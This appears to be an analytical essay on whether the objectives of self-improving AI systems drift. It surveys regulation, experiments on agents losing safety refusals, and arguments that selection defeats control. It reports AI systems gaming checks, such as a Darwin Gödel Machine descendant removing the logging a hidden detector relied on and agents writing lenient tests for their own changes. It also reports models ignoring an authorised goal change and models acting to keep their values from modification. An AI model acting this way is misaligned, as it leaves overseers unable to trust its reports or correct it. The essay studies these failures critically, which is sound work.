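The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get approval for future changes in advance by submitting a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. The agency first issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) suggested then that they might be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. The current version of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined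 Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), dates from August 2025. A plan contains the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the changes it described without a new application for each one. Other changes may still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

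This works much like projection in adaptive control and has a similar weakness, because somebody has to know the safe range beforehand. A plan might cover thousands of retraining rounds that all use the same method, but Cursor's repairs changed the method itself. A manufacturer that needed to make such a change might have to ask for approval before fixing the fault, or go back to an earlier version while it waited.

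The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. Its definition of an AI system, in the text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and allows objectives to be explicit or implicit. Its stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, not to ordinary coding assistants.

Two provisions of the EU AI Act cover high-risk systems that continue to learn after deployment. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check a system must pass before sale, after any substantial modification. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A system that changed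 in other ways as it learned would therefore need a new assessment, at least in principle. The Act also requires providers to monitor their products after sale. One reason given in the version hosted by AI Act Explorer is that some systems continue to "learn" in use.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

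Rules like these also rely on someone to do the monitoring. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found that experts widely recommend monitoring after release but seldom specify which results should trigger action or who is responsible. In a survey it cites, 84% of frameworks for introducing AI into healthcare covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that departments set warning and stop thresholds in advance, keep a plan for returning to the previous version, and investigate the cause of a decline before retraining.

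### Who stopped the drift, and how fast

In each of these cases, people corrected the drift or could have. The time it took depended mostly on whether anyone was looking at the right measure.

| Case | Time until correction | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | within 24 hours | Microsoft took it offline |
| GPT-4o update | about three days for a partial fix, five for the full one | OpenAI changed the instructions, then restored the old version |
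| Composer's reward hacking | not published | Cursor changed the reward |
| Kopanitsa's four clinical systems | none in 18 to 24 months | the study included only systems left unchanged |
| Three clinical models, 2014–2023 | 12 recalibrations over ten years | a monitoring procedure triggered them |

Anyone who read Tay's posts could see that it had failed. Other failures are harder to notice. Sycophancy passed a user trial because users found it pleasant, and miscalibrated risk estimates can go unnoticed for months because the outcomes arrive late. Failures that nobody notices don't get published, so the published record probably makes correction look more reliable than it is.

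A fast response matters more when a system updates quickly. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise the problem and respond with new instructions. A model on Cursor's schedule could go through 14 updates in that time, each trained partly on the reactions of people using the faulty version. Restoring an old copy would still undo all 14, if the developer had kept one and knew how far back to go.

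People also had a fixed standard for correcting these systems, such as the earlier version of GPT-4o, the error rates measured before release, or a reward that only engineers could edit. None of the systems chose its final objective or could alter the standard people used to judge it. The commercial record is therefore not enough to determine whether drift would stay bounded in a system that could do both.

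## What happens to AI agents' objectives when they improve themselves in experiments?

In experiments, agents that improve themselves often become less careful. Some stop refusing harmful requests, some lose a habit they learned in training, and some drift from the goal in their instructions. It is much less clear that any of them acquired a new final objective. No experiment below let an agent choose one, and the runs were short, from a few rounds to a few hundred steps.

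### Four routes to a less careful agent

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They tested changes to four parts of an agent: its language model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the order of steps in which it calls the model).

To test the effect on weights, researchers compared models that had trained themselves, some by the Absolute Zero method, with the models they started from. They counted the safe answers each model gave to standard sets of harmful requests, such as the 400 in the HarmBench benchmark. Every model that had trained on self-generated data gave fewer safe answers afterwards, although the data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. Another system, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by practising on its own recent failures. It refused harmful instructions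 and avoided phishing sites before this practice, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites.

Memory had a large effect even when the model's weights were fixed. A coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder spent three rounds on software problems and wrote notes on the strategies that had worked. With these notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. It produced what was asked in 20.6% of cases and neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining 25%.

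A second memory test used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers filled the memory by hand with past actions and the feedback each had received. In one case, the model advised a user who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply, because reassurance had received good feedback before. Leading models chose the action with the best record over the user's or the company's real interests in more than 60% of cases, but never did so with an empty memory. Only the memory differed, so it explains the change, but the test didn't measure how often an agent left to itself would build up such a misleading memory.

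The tool experiments are weaker evidence of drift. In 25 cases, an agent first did a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and could write a tool for it. It then did a similar job where that tool, or a careless use of it, would create a security hole. Eight models failed the second job 65.5% of the time on average. Agents also rarely noticed malicious code hidden in public software they were about to adopt, and the best model rejected only 7.28% of it. But the tests had no earlier, safer version of the agents for comparison, so the agents may have been just as careless from the start.

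A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds revising a model's workflow, meaning the way its calls fitted together, on coding problems. The winning workflow looked harmless: it made three attempts at each problem and then picked one. But the picking step could favour more detailed answers, which could be more dangerous when someone asked for malicious code.

Shao and colleagues then tried simple warnings. They told the agent with the memory to treat its notes as references, not rules, and added a safety reminder to the picking step.

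| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 3 rounds | refuses to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory, 3 rounds | produces the malicious code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow, 20 rounds | refuses to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow, 20 rounds | produces the malicious code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The warnings reversed between 20% and 38% of the decline. After one model had updated its weights through self-training, extra safety training raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Asking agents to assess public software before adopting it worked best, raising one model's rejection rate for malicious code from 7.28% to 69%.

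### Would ordinary training have done the same?

Shao and colleagues compared self-trained models with their earlier versions, but not with models that had trained for as long on data chosen by people, so the results don't show that *self*-improvement caused the decline. Ordinary training can have a similar effect. An October 2026 survey by Pu and colleagues cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which a single pass of training on harmless examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 more likely to comply with harmful requests.

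Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is shallow. Developers usually add it late, and almost any further training can erode it. This explanation is plausible for a chatbot that has learned to refuse, but it fits some of the Absolute Zero results less well, because those models began as base models, which haven't yet had most of the training that teaches refusal.

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code also made it behave badly in areas unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*. This looks more like a change in the model's general tendencies than the loss of a single restraint, so it may be better evidence for step 3 of the claim than any drop in refusals.

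This experiment did not involve self-improvement, though, because the researchers picked the insecure examples on purpose. A self-training agent would have to produce such examples itself, which could happen if careless code scored well on its tests. The agent would then be training on careless code that nobody had chosen. Pu and colleagues are cautious about the size of the effect, and write only that broader undesirable responses can appear "under some conditions".

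They also describe two findings from 2026 in which adaptation in one setting affected behaviour in another. Ying and colleagues found that a single step of adaptation in a bidding game favoured transferable deception. Mao and colleagues found that agents that stored users' claims became more sycophantic in new conversations.

### Steady decline, sudden collapse or a plateau

Shao and colleagues measured safety during self-improvement for two of their four routes. They trained two models with Absolute Zero for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually, with no sign that a single step caused the decline.

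By contrast, a simulated customer-service agent with a growing memory stayed about equally safe for more than 50 rounds, then deteriorated abruptly at round 60. It would have looked stable in a test that ended after 50 rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it linked refunds with ratings. Each checkpoint used only ten test queries, so the exact timing is uncertain.

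Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied how a model can lose a useful habit. They used two standard methods, DPO and GRPO, to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on hard mathematics problems. They then let it solve easy problems, which seldom needed the tool, and kept the results in its prompt without changing its weights. After each round, they tested it on hard problems again.

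| Model | Tool use at the start, after 2 rounds, after 5 | Accuracy at the start and after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without the extra training | 45.2%, 38.2%, 24.8% | 54.8%, 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with DPO | 59.2%, 45.2%, 28.7% | 62.4%, 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO | 57.3%, 32.5%, 17.2% | 59.2%, 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6%, 45.2%, 47.1% | 32.5%, 25.5% |

The Qwen models' tool use was still falling when the experiment ended, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell early and then levelled off. The two trained models lost the most and finished less accurate than the untrained one.

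Han and colleagues interpret such changes as a move towards self-interested strategies, but in this experiment the change lowered the agent's own reward. The agent lost 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for answering without it, and earned 5 for a correct answer to a hard problem. The GRPO model cut its tool use by about 40 percentage points, which gained it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 units per hard problem, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, which lost it 0.14 × 5 = 0.7. An agent that had switched to maximising its rewards would have kept using the tool. The model seems more likely to have carried a habit over from the easy problems.

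The same researchers also tested a case where breaking the rule could benefit the models. Eight copies of a model chose whether to collude in each of three rounds of a game. In a typical version, colluders gained 20% if enough others joined in and lost 20% otherwise. Training had made the models less likely to collude. In the version that required four colluders, it had lowered the collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with one method and to 35.7% with the other. Collusion succeeded early and then spread when two or four colluders were enough, but early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed. The same trained model could therefore drift away from its training or back towards it, depending on which behaviour was rewarded.

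A change in an agent's behaviour can persist after its cause is removed. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on hyperagents, which are programs that rewrite both their own code and their method of rewriting it. Some of the benchmark tasks involved websites with untrustworthy security certificates, so the program added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Its descendants inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks. They kept doing so after further rounds on a clean benchmark, presumably because the clean tasks didn't penalise it.

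### An index of goal drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure drift directly while a model improved its work. They gave Qwen3-8B 189 tasks, split equally among programming, mathematics and truthful question-answering, and allowed up to 20 improvement cycles on each. Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in the output's meaning (weighted 0.38), statistical profile (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). They set the stopping threshold at 0.44, based on a small calibration run of 18 tasks with three cycles each.

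The index averaged 0.320 for programming, 0.330 for mathematics and 0.354 for truthfulness. It rose at first and levelled off by the third to fifth cycle. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, but by only 3.8% in truthfulness. Truthfulness was also the only area where the model broke the rules it had been set, with 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications.

The drift appears to stay within limits, but the safeguards make this result hard to interpret. A run stopped whenever the index passed its threshold, so the averages were bound to look fairly low. The main results include no runs without the safeguards, so they can't show whether drift would have levelled off by itself. Sahoo and colleagues also give two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that settled, 91.5% and 27.5%. In 68 of the 189 tasks, the index was still trending upwards.

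The larger difficulty is that the index measures changes in text. Suppose a model replaces a wrong solution with a right one, and the four changes come to 0.6 for meaning, 0.3 for statistical profile, 0.2 for structure and 0.1 for vocabulary. If the index simply adds them up by weight, the result is

0.38 × 0.6 + 0.29 × 0.3 + 0.21 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 0.1 ≈ 0.37,

which is above the average in all three areas, though the model was trying to solve the same problem throughout. A model whose objective had changed could also go on writing much the same text for as long as that suited it.

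### Keeping to a goal over a long job

Other experiments test whether an agent that can't change itself sticks to an assigned goal as its record of past actions grows. This matters for self-improvement because many self-improving agents learn from such records.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent had to maximise profits or minimise carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals. The agents then received emails and news articles with arguments for the other goal, but no orders to switch to it. To measure drift, the researchers took the share of the budget an agent invested in stocks that suited its goal in an undisturbed run and subtracted the share in the test run. An agent that invested 80% correctly when undisturbed and 60% under pressure would have a drift of 0.2.

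When the instructions simply stated the goal, average drift over 20 runs reached between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to make profits and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Drift fell sharply in every model when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

A harder version tested whether a subgoal could turn into a final objective. The agent had to make money as a step towards cutting emissions, then notice when it had made enough and switch to cutting them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of making money.

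To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most models then drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the cause. When the researchers instead filled the record with examples of the agent answering in gibberish, drift grew with the number of examples. Agents seem to copy their own past behaviour, although the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

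Models improved quickly on this test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated it with ten runs per model and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any of the newer models. They then let the older GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and gave its record to a newer model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had barely drifted on their own, continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the original goal. In another version, the older model had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to making profits. Ten steps after the switch was due, the newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned fully to the profit goal within ten steps.

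A newer model that inherits a weaker one's record is much like a successor in a line of self-improving systems. The experiment suggests that a more capable successor won't necessarily correct its predecessor's mistakes, even when it can read the original instructions. But a real successor would usually inherit from a version closer to itself, and might have fewer mistakes to correct.

Menon and colleagues also tested an authorised change of goal. After the agents had spent 15 steps making profits, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make lower emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept making profits, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. This bears on step 4 of the claim because it shows that an agent can fail to respond to a correction out of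 something like inertia, without any sign that it was protecting its goal.

### When an agent can reach its own measure

The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents rewrite their own code, and in one experiment they were supposed to stop inventing the results of tools. Pu and colleagues report that a descendant gamed the test by removing the logging that the detector relied on, without correcting the fault, even though the detector was hidden from the agents. This behaviour is consistent with an unchanged objective of scoring well. An overseer who looked only at the score would have thought the agent had stopped inventing results.

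Two experiments from 2026 come closer to a system that sets its own tests. Guo and colleagues let evolving agents write the tests that decided whether to accept their changes. The agents' results on their own tests could stay good while their performance on protected tests got worse. Requiring changes to pass outside tests reduced the damage.

In the other experiment, an evaluator evolved together with the skills it was judging. When the researchers removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, one of its measures passed the work in almost every case, so it could no longer distinguish good work from bad. This is roughly what we would expect from control theory's equations for a moving target. A separate score for the skills improved at the same time, so not everything had failed.

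### Values that hold, and repairs that work

An agent may also depart from its instructions because its trained values have stayed the same. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, an agent had to skip a security check to save time, or always had to run it. The code included comments in favour of the opposite choice. The researchers ran each combination ten times with these comments and ten times without them.

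When GPT-5 mini was told to skip the check, comments about security led it to break that instruction in every run by the ninth task. When it was told to run the check, comments about speed hardly ever led it to skip it. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both showed the same asymmetry on privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite asymmetry, exporting users' data without anonymising it when the comments urged it to.

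GPT-5 mini drifted far from its instructions but stayed close to what it had learned about security in training. This is reassuring for anyone worried that models lose their trained values under pressure, but Saebo and colleagues point out that an attacker who can edit the code could exploit this attachment to security by inventing security concerns.

Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models sometimes try to keep their values from being modified, even when no prompt tells them to. This is some of the best evidence that trained models can act to preserve their goals, as theorists predicted, and it supports step 4 of the claim more than step 3.

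Self-improvement that selects for safety can also make a system safer. Pu and colleagues cite a method called SIGMA, in which a model generates its own exercises from a written specification of good behaviour and judges its own answers. One round improved safety on the tests used and preserved general ability. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2026), a web agent became more prone to unsafe actions when its memory contained harmless tasks it had carried out. Memories of refusing tasks made it less prone to unsafe actions, but it also refused more legitimate requests.

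In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which AI systems that do alignment research mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they were assigned. This suggests that such failures can be corrected, and that people may not have to do it without help. But these failures had already been identified. A system whose objectives drift might fail in a way nobody has thought to look for, and a mitigation that works today may stop working if the system keeps changing.

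### A new objective or a lost restraint?

Most of these experiments can't establish that an objective changed. Researchers would need to see an agent pursue something new in varied situations, preferably even when this hinders its old aims. Refusal tests measure whether an agent complies with a harmful request. An agent that stops refusing may still be carrying out requests as it was trained to, with one fewer restraint.

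The customer-service agent's behavior is closer to a change of objective. High ratings were meant to indicate good service, but the agent began to pursue them at the company's expense. This resembles the motivation drift Herd and colleagues describe. But the change was in the agent's memory, not its weights, so clearing the memory would probably have undone it.

Arike and colleagues asked each model at the end of a run what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong one, while GPT-4o mini usually did, and across models the answers closely matched the measured drift. For some models, then, the goal itself seems to have changed within a single run. Menon and colleagues, however, found that newer models often identified the right goal but still failed to sell the old stocks. Unclear wording was part of the problem, since GPT-5 mini recovered completely once the prompt specified that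 the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal.

People set the final objective in every one of these experiments, through a prompt, a reward or a benchmark. Even the agents that wrote their own tests worked on tasks that people gave them. The strongest reading of step 1, in which a system chooses what it pursues for its own sake, therefore remains untested.

### How little long-run evidence exists

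The runs are also short for testing whether objectives drift without limit. Pu and colleagues list how long researchers have followed some leading self-improving systems: one agent for 15 edits to its own code, another system for two training cycles, a third for 20 or 40 rounds of experience, and hyperagents for 100 rounds of search. They warn against comparing these figures, because an edit, a training cycle and a round of search expose a system to very different amounts of change.

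Researchers can't distinguish a slow decline from a plateau in a short run. In an invented example, one agent loses 1% of its remaining refusals every round, without end, while another starts losing them at the same rate but levels off at 60% of its starting level. After 15 rounds, the first would have 86% of its refusals left and the second about 87.5%. After 200 rounds, they would have 13% and 60%. With the usual noise in such tests, nobody could tell from the first 15 rounds which agent would level off.

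Few experiments isolate the effect of recursive self-improvement either. The cleanest design starts two copies of a system from the same state, with the same budget, and has one improve itself by the old method and the other by the revised method. Pu and colleagues cite a review of 114 studies by Chen and colleagues. In 26 of the studies, researchers claimed to have improved the procedure that makes improvements, but only four compared the old and new procedures from the same starting point with the same budget.

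Pu and colleagues also examined six systems that reuse a revised method of improvement. Most of the evidence on these systems is about their ability. Much less of it follows the same system over time to see whether it still respects its limits and whether people can still intervene.

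## Does selection among self-changing systems make harmful drift unavoidable?

Selection can change what a population of AI systems pursues even if no single system ever changes its objective. If 1% of the AI agents in use try to make people dependent on them, and the ratio of their number to that of other agents grows by 10% each quarter, they will make up half of all agents after about 12 years. The average objective would drift in this way even if every agent guarded its own objective as carefully as the realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues.

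Selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in survival or reproduction, but it doesn't need biology. The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that selection "works in silico just as well as in carbon".

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that selection makes harmful drift unavoidable. They call their theory *substrate-needs convergence*, where the substrate is the physical material a system is made of. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of forum posts about the theory, nobody can build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that stays compatible with biological life, even in principle. If that is right, it is the best available support for calling the instability inherent.

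### Machines that maintain themselves

In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo sets out the argument in nine steps without saying whether he accepts it. The argument is meant to apply even to a superintelligent AI that starts out aligned.

The argument that harmful drift is unavoidable begins with the premise that a self-improving system can't stop changing. Ellen, in *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, considers an AI that runs its own mines, chip factories and power stations. Its hardware wears out, so it has to keep making new parts, which vary slightly. The AI also keeps learning, which adds new code. Ellen counts any stable arrangement inside the hardware as code, so a small difference in a circuit can spread just as a program can. He says that anyone who denies the system would evolve must assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever had an advantage over the others.

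The next premise is that variants accumulate if their effects help them last or multiply. Petillo compares them to cancer cells, most of which the immune system suppresses. Ellen compares them to the parasite *Toxoplasma*, which reaches its next host by making infected rats lose their fear of cats. The rat's far greater capability doesn't protect it. Ellen thinks this comparison is incomplete because, unlike the parasite, a variant that gets more factories built would help the AI that carries it. He expects selection to remove the restraints that protect people, because those restraints would slow the AI's growth.

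The argument also assumes that machines and people need different conditions. Silicon melts at about 1,400 °C, and chips can survive temperatures and pressures that people can't. As the machines spread, they would make the Earth uninhabitable for people without anyone intending it.

Critics on the forums suggested that the machines could live somewhere else, such as in orbit or in another galaxy. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* replies that the barrier between the two kinds of life would have to be perfect for all time, since one "pinhole" would be enough to defeat it. Ellen asks only for an acceptably small chance of extinction over about 500 years. Keeping that chance below 1% would require an average risk of no more than about one in 50,000 a year, which is demanding but short of perfection.

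### More to control than any controller can handle

The remaining premise, Petillo's fifth step, is that preserving the AI's goals takes more control than any possible system could have. Ellen divides control into five stages: detecting what is happening, modelling it, simulating its effects, comparing them with a reference and correcting them. Each stage misses something, and he says the gaps multiply. If each stage handled 99% of the effects that matter, all five together would handle 0.99⁵, or about 95%. At 90% per stage, they would handle about 59%.

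Errors also become harder to detect and define as systems grow. A computer can repair a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy, but it can't judge a sentence just by looking for the word "kill", which might refer to a murder or to blocking a bill in parliament. A neural network can contain a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, and finding it may take an impractical amount of computing. For a whole system of mines, factories and data centres, it may not be clear what counts as an error. Ellen argues that adding a second controller doesn't solve the problem, because it would also have to keep learning and would need its own controller.

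This inequality resembles the *law of requisite variety*, which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. Variety here is the number of different states something can be in. Suppose that *D* different disturbances can affect a system and that its regulator has *R* possible responses. If no single response can make two disturbances end in the same outcome, then

number of different outcomes ≥ *D*/*R*.

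A controller with four possible responses to 12 possible disturbances cannot reduce the number of outcomes below three. It would need 12 responses to hold the system to one outcome. Landry and Ellen similarly argue that an AI's parts can affect one another and the world in vastly more ways than a controller can track or respond to.

But Ashby's law limits the number of outcomes, not how bad they are. If all three remaining outcomes are acceptable, four responses are enough. A controller also doesn't need to respond to disturbances that don't affect the outcome. A room contains more than 10²⁶ air molecules, yet a thermostat that can only switch the heating on or off keeps the temperature nearly constant, because the molecules' motions average out. Similarly, a controller that had to keep the Earth habitable would need to keep quantities such as temperature, oxygen and toxins within bounds,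 but it would not need to model every circuit.

Petillo anticipates part of this reply. He says that errors cancel out in a gas but grow exponentially when three bodies orbit one another, and that the real world may be more like the three bodies. However, a controller can often manage a system it can't predict if it keeps measuring and correcting. Space agencies have kept spacecraft near an unstable point between the Earth and the Sun for decades by firing their thrusters every few months, without needing to know years in advance which way a spacecraft will start to drift.

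It is harder to know whether measuring a few quantities would give enough warning. A backdoor doesn't change the temperature until something triggers it. By the time the air had become dangerous, the machines responsible might be difficult to stop, and Petillo points out in the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* that a shutdown would favour whichever parts were hardest to shut down. The controller has to act before the damage becomes irreversible, and whether it can depends on how fast the harm develops and how early it shows. We can't learn either by counting possible effects.

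### How much variation would there be?

Selection cannot occur if every copy is identical, and engineers can make copying extremely accurate. Suppose a stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and errors are independent. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of error falls to about three in a trillion. With seven copies, it is below one in 10²².

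In the discussion of Ellen's *The Control Problem* (2023), a critic suggested that an aligned AI could give its successor enough error correction to stay practically uncorrupted until the end of the universe. Ellen replied that this attributes a "magical quality" to error correction. Correcting a program's bits is little evidence that the program will behave well in new circumstances.

He is right that accurate copying isn't enough. The meaning of a perfectly copied objective can still shift as the system's concepts change, as Herd and colleagues argued. And a system that learns has to change, so error correction can protect only the parts that stay the same.

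But those parts could include the objective. A commenter on *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* proposed a fixed core that stores its goals redundantly and controls other systems, which can adapt but can't act on their own. This resembles adaptive control, where the settings change but the reference stays fixed. The commenter asked whether there was a strong refutation, and Ellen referred to written answers by Landry. In Ellen's view, the parts around the core would still evolve, and some would eventually escape its control.

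The controller can prevent harmful drift without catching every copy of a harmful variant. If the variant multiplies 3% faster than its rivals each generation, removing 3% of its copies each generation is enough to make its share of the population shrink. But this doesn't work on variants the controller can't recognise, and those are the ones that survive selection. An unrecognised variant that started as a millionth of the population and kept a 3% advantage would make up half of it after about 467 generations.

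Ellen criticises a similar 2007 calculation by Yudkowsky, in which a gene with a 3% advantage takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Ellen objects that software can spread between existing machines in milliseconds, without waiting for a new generation of hardware. He also says that no variant has a constant advantage. For example, the gene for sickle-cell disease protects against malaria but is no help where there is no malaria. Faster spread makes selection more dangerous, but changing advantages could weaken it, because a variant that keeps losing its advantage may never take over.

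Ellen expects extinction to take at most hundreds of years, while one of his critics doubts that the effect would be measurable before the Sun explodes. Neither has calculated a rate. Ellen says the calculation is beyond him, and that Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg planned to work through some of it at a workshop but got distracted. He does predict, by extrapolating the growth of energy use, that waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead within 400 years. That would take growth of roughly 3% a year, which multiplies energy use more than 100,000 times over four centuries. The same growth would produce the same heat even if AI never evolved, so the prediction isn't evidence for substrate-needs convergence.

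### Engineering successes and a different kind of error

Critics in the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argue that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that a superintelligence should do better. One imagined 100 layers of defence, each reporting faults in the others so the AI could replace any faulty layer, and argued that evolution would have to defeat all the layers at once.

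If each layer missed a harmful variant 10% of the time, and the misses were independent, all ten layers would miss it once in ten billion. But if one variant in a million exploited a flaw all the layers shared, adding more layers with that flaw wouldn't stop it. The critic suggested building the monitors differently from one another. That would help, but it is hard to be sure they share no flaw.

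Landry responded with the example of a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight. The manufacturer and the regulator had safety procedures, and two earlier crashes had given them good reason to be careful, but small oversights still combined to cause a serious failure. He accepts that control usually works for most problems but denies that it works every time. The example shows that errors can combine, but in this case they didn't keep compounding. The aircraft landed safely, and the regulator grounded similar aircraft for inspection.

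In *Lenses of Control*, Petillo gives a better answer by arguing that the critics are talking about a different kind of error. Engineers are good at making a system do what they intended, but they put much less effort into controlling its effects on the wider world. Jet aircraft seldom crash, yet they harm society in ways their designers did little to prevent, and the uses people found for them, such as war, influenced what engineers built next. The plough made larger harvests possible, which led to denser populations, powerful elites and large-scale warfare. An AI could likewise succeed at every task and still change the world in ways that favour its own growth.

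This is a good reply to the argument from low failure rates, but it doesn't show that nobody can control side effects. For example, when scientists discovered that certain refrigerants were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. Petillo responds to such examples by saying that people have a lasting reason to repair the living world because they depend on it, while an AI does not. But an aligned AI would also have a reason, because it would care about people. Showing that it must eventually lose this reason requires the disputed premise about control.

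Cancer raises a similar question. Large whales have roughly a thousand times as many cells as people but don't get a thousand times as much cancer, so a body's defences can keep pace with its size. Ellen could reply that evolution maintains these defences because they help the whale reproduce, and that it wouldn't maintain defences that protect a different species. That objection holds if the AI's parts compete freely. But if the controller decides which parts to copy and favours those that are safe for people, safety helps a part spread.

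### The missing proof

Several commenters on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* agreed that the premise about control was the main crux. One asked for a link to the proof. The person who replied said the reasoning takes long conversations to convey, and asked whether the reader would recognise "a bunch of squiggles on a whiteboard" as a proof. Petillo said somebody else was working on a proof. He also admitted that the central claim, that an AI's complexity outpaces its capacity for control, depends on mathematics he doesn't understand.

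He did offer a compact formula for the dispute:

*y* = *xᵃ* − *xᵇ*,

where *y* is the AI's effect on the world, *x* is its capability, *a* is how fast control grows with capability, and *b* is how fast the things that need controlling grow. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, an AI with a capability of 0.5 has a small positive effect of 0.125, but one with a capability of 10 has an effect of −900. If *a* and *b* change places, the effect at 10 is +900. The formula therefore doesn't tell us which side is right.

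A larger *b* also doesn't determine the capability at which danger begins. If control starts out 1,000 times stronger, so that *y* = 1,000*x*² − *x*³, the effect stays positive until *x* reaches 1,000. Complexity might eventually outgrow control, but only at a level of capability nobody needs to reach.

Landry relies on what appears to be Rice's theorem, which states that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. He infers that we can't know whether an AI is aligned. But the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about one particular program, especially one designed to make the proof easy. For example, anyone can check that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never print anything else.

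Landry argues that an AI that learns is equivalent to the general case, because nobody can predict what it will learn. That doesn't follow. Engineers can't predict the settings an adaptive controller will learn either, but they can prove that some of these controllers keep the error bounded. Nobody knows how to prove this for an advanced AI, but that doesn't make it impossible.

Critics also suggested that an aligned AI would understand the argument and act on it. It could stop modifying itself, or help people for 20 years and then destroy itself. Petillo added that it might deliberately stay dependent on people for its maintenance, but replied that somebody else would then build an AI without these limits. That reply is plausible, but if the self-limiting AI would be safe by itself, the danger comes from competition between builders and isn't inherent in every design.

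The argument also covers fewer systems than the claim does, because an AI could set its own objectives and keep improving while people ran the factories that made its chips. Ellen doesn't expect fully autonomous AI in the next few years. He also mentions Igor Krawczuk's argument that it may never exist, because the machinery would cost too much and human workers are so adaptable.

### Competition without self-sufficient machines

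Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, needs much weaker premises. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition could make selection a dominant force in AI development by weakening the effect of human safety measures. His conclusion is also weaker, since he argues that the most influential future AIs could turn out selfish but doesn't claim that controlling AI is impossible. Selfishness would make it easier for these AIs to take control from people, which would allow more selfishness.

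*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls traits "selfish" if they expand AIs' influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends harm or even knows what a human is. Its examples include an AI that automates people's jobs and one that helps build more intelligent AIs that people understand less well. Such systems could be harmful, but finding more of them wouldn't show that AIs had begun to pursue their own survival.

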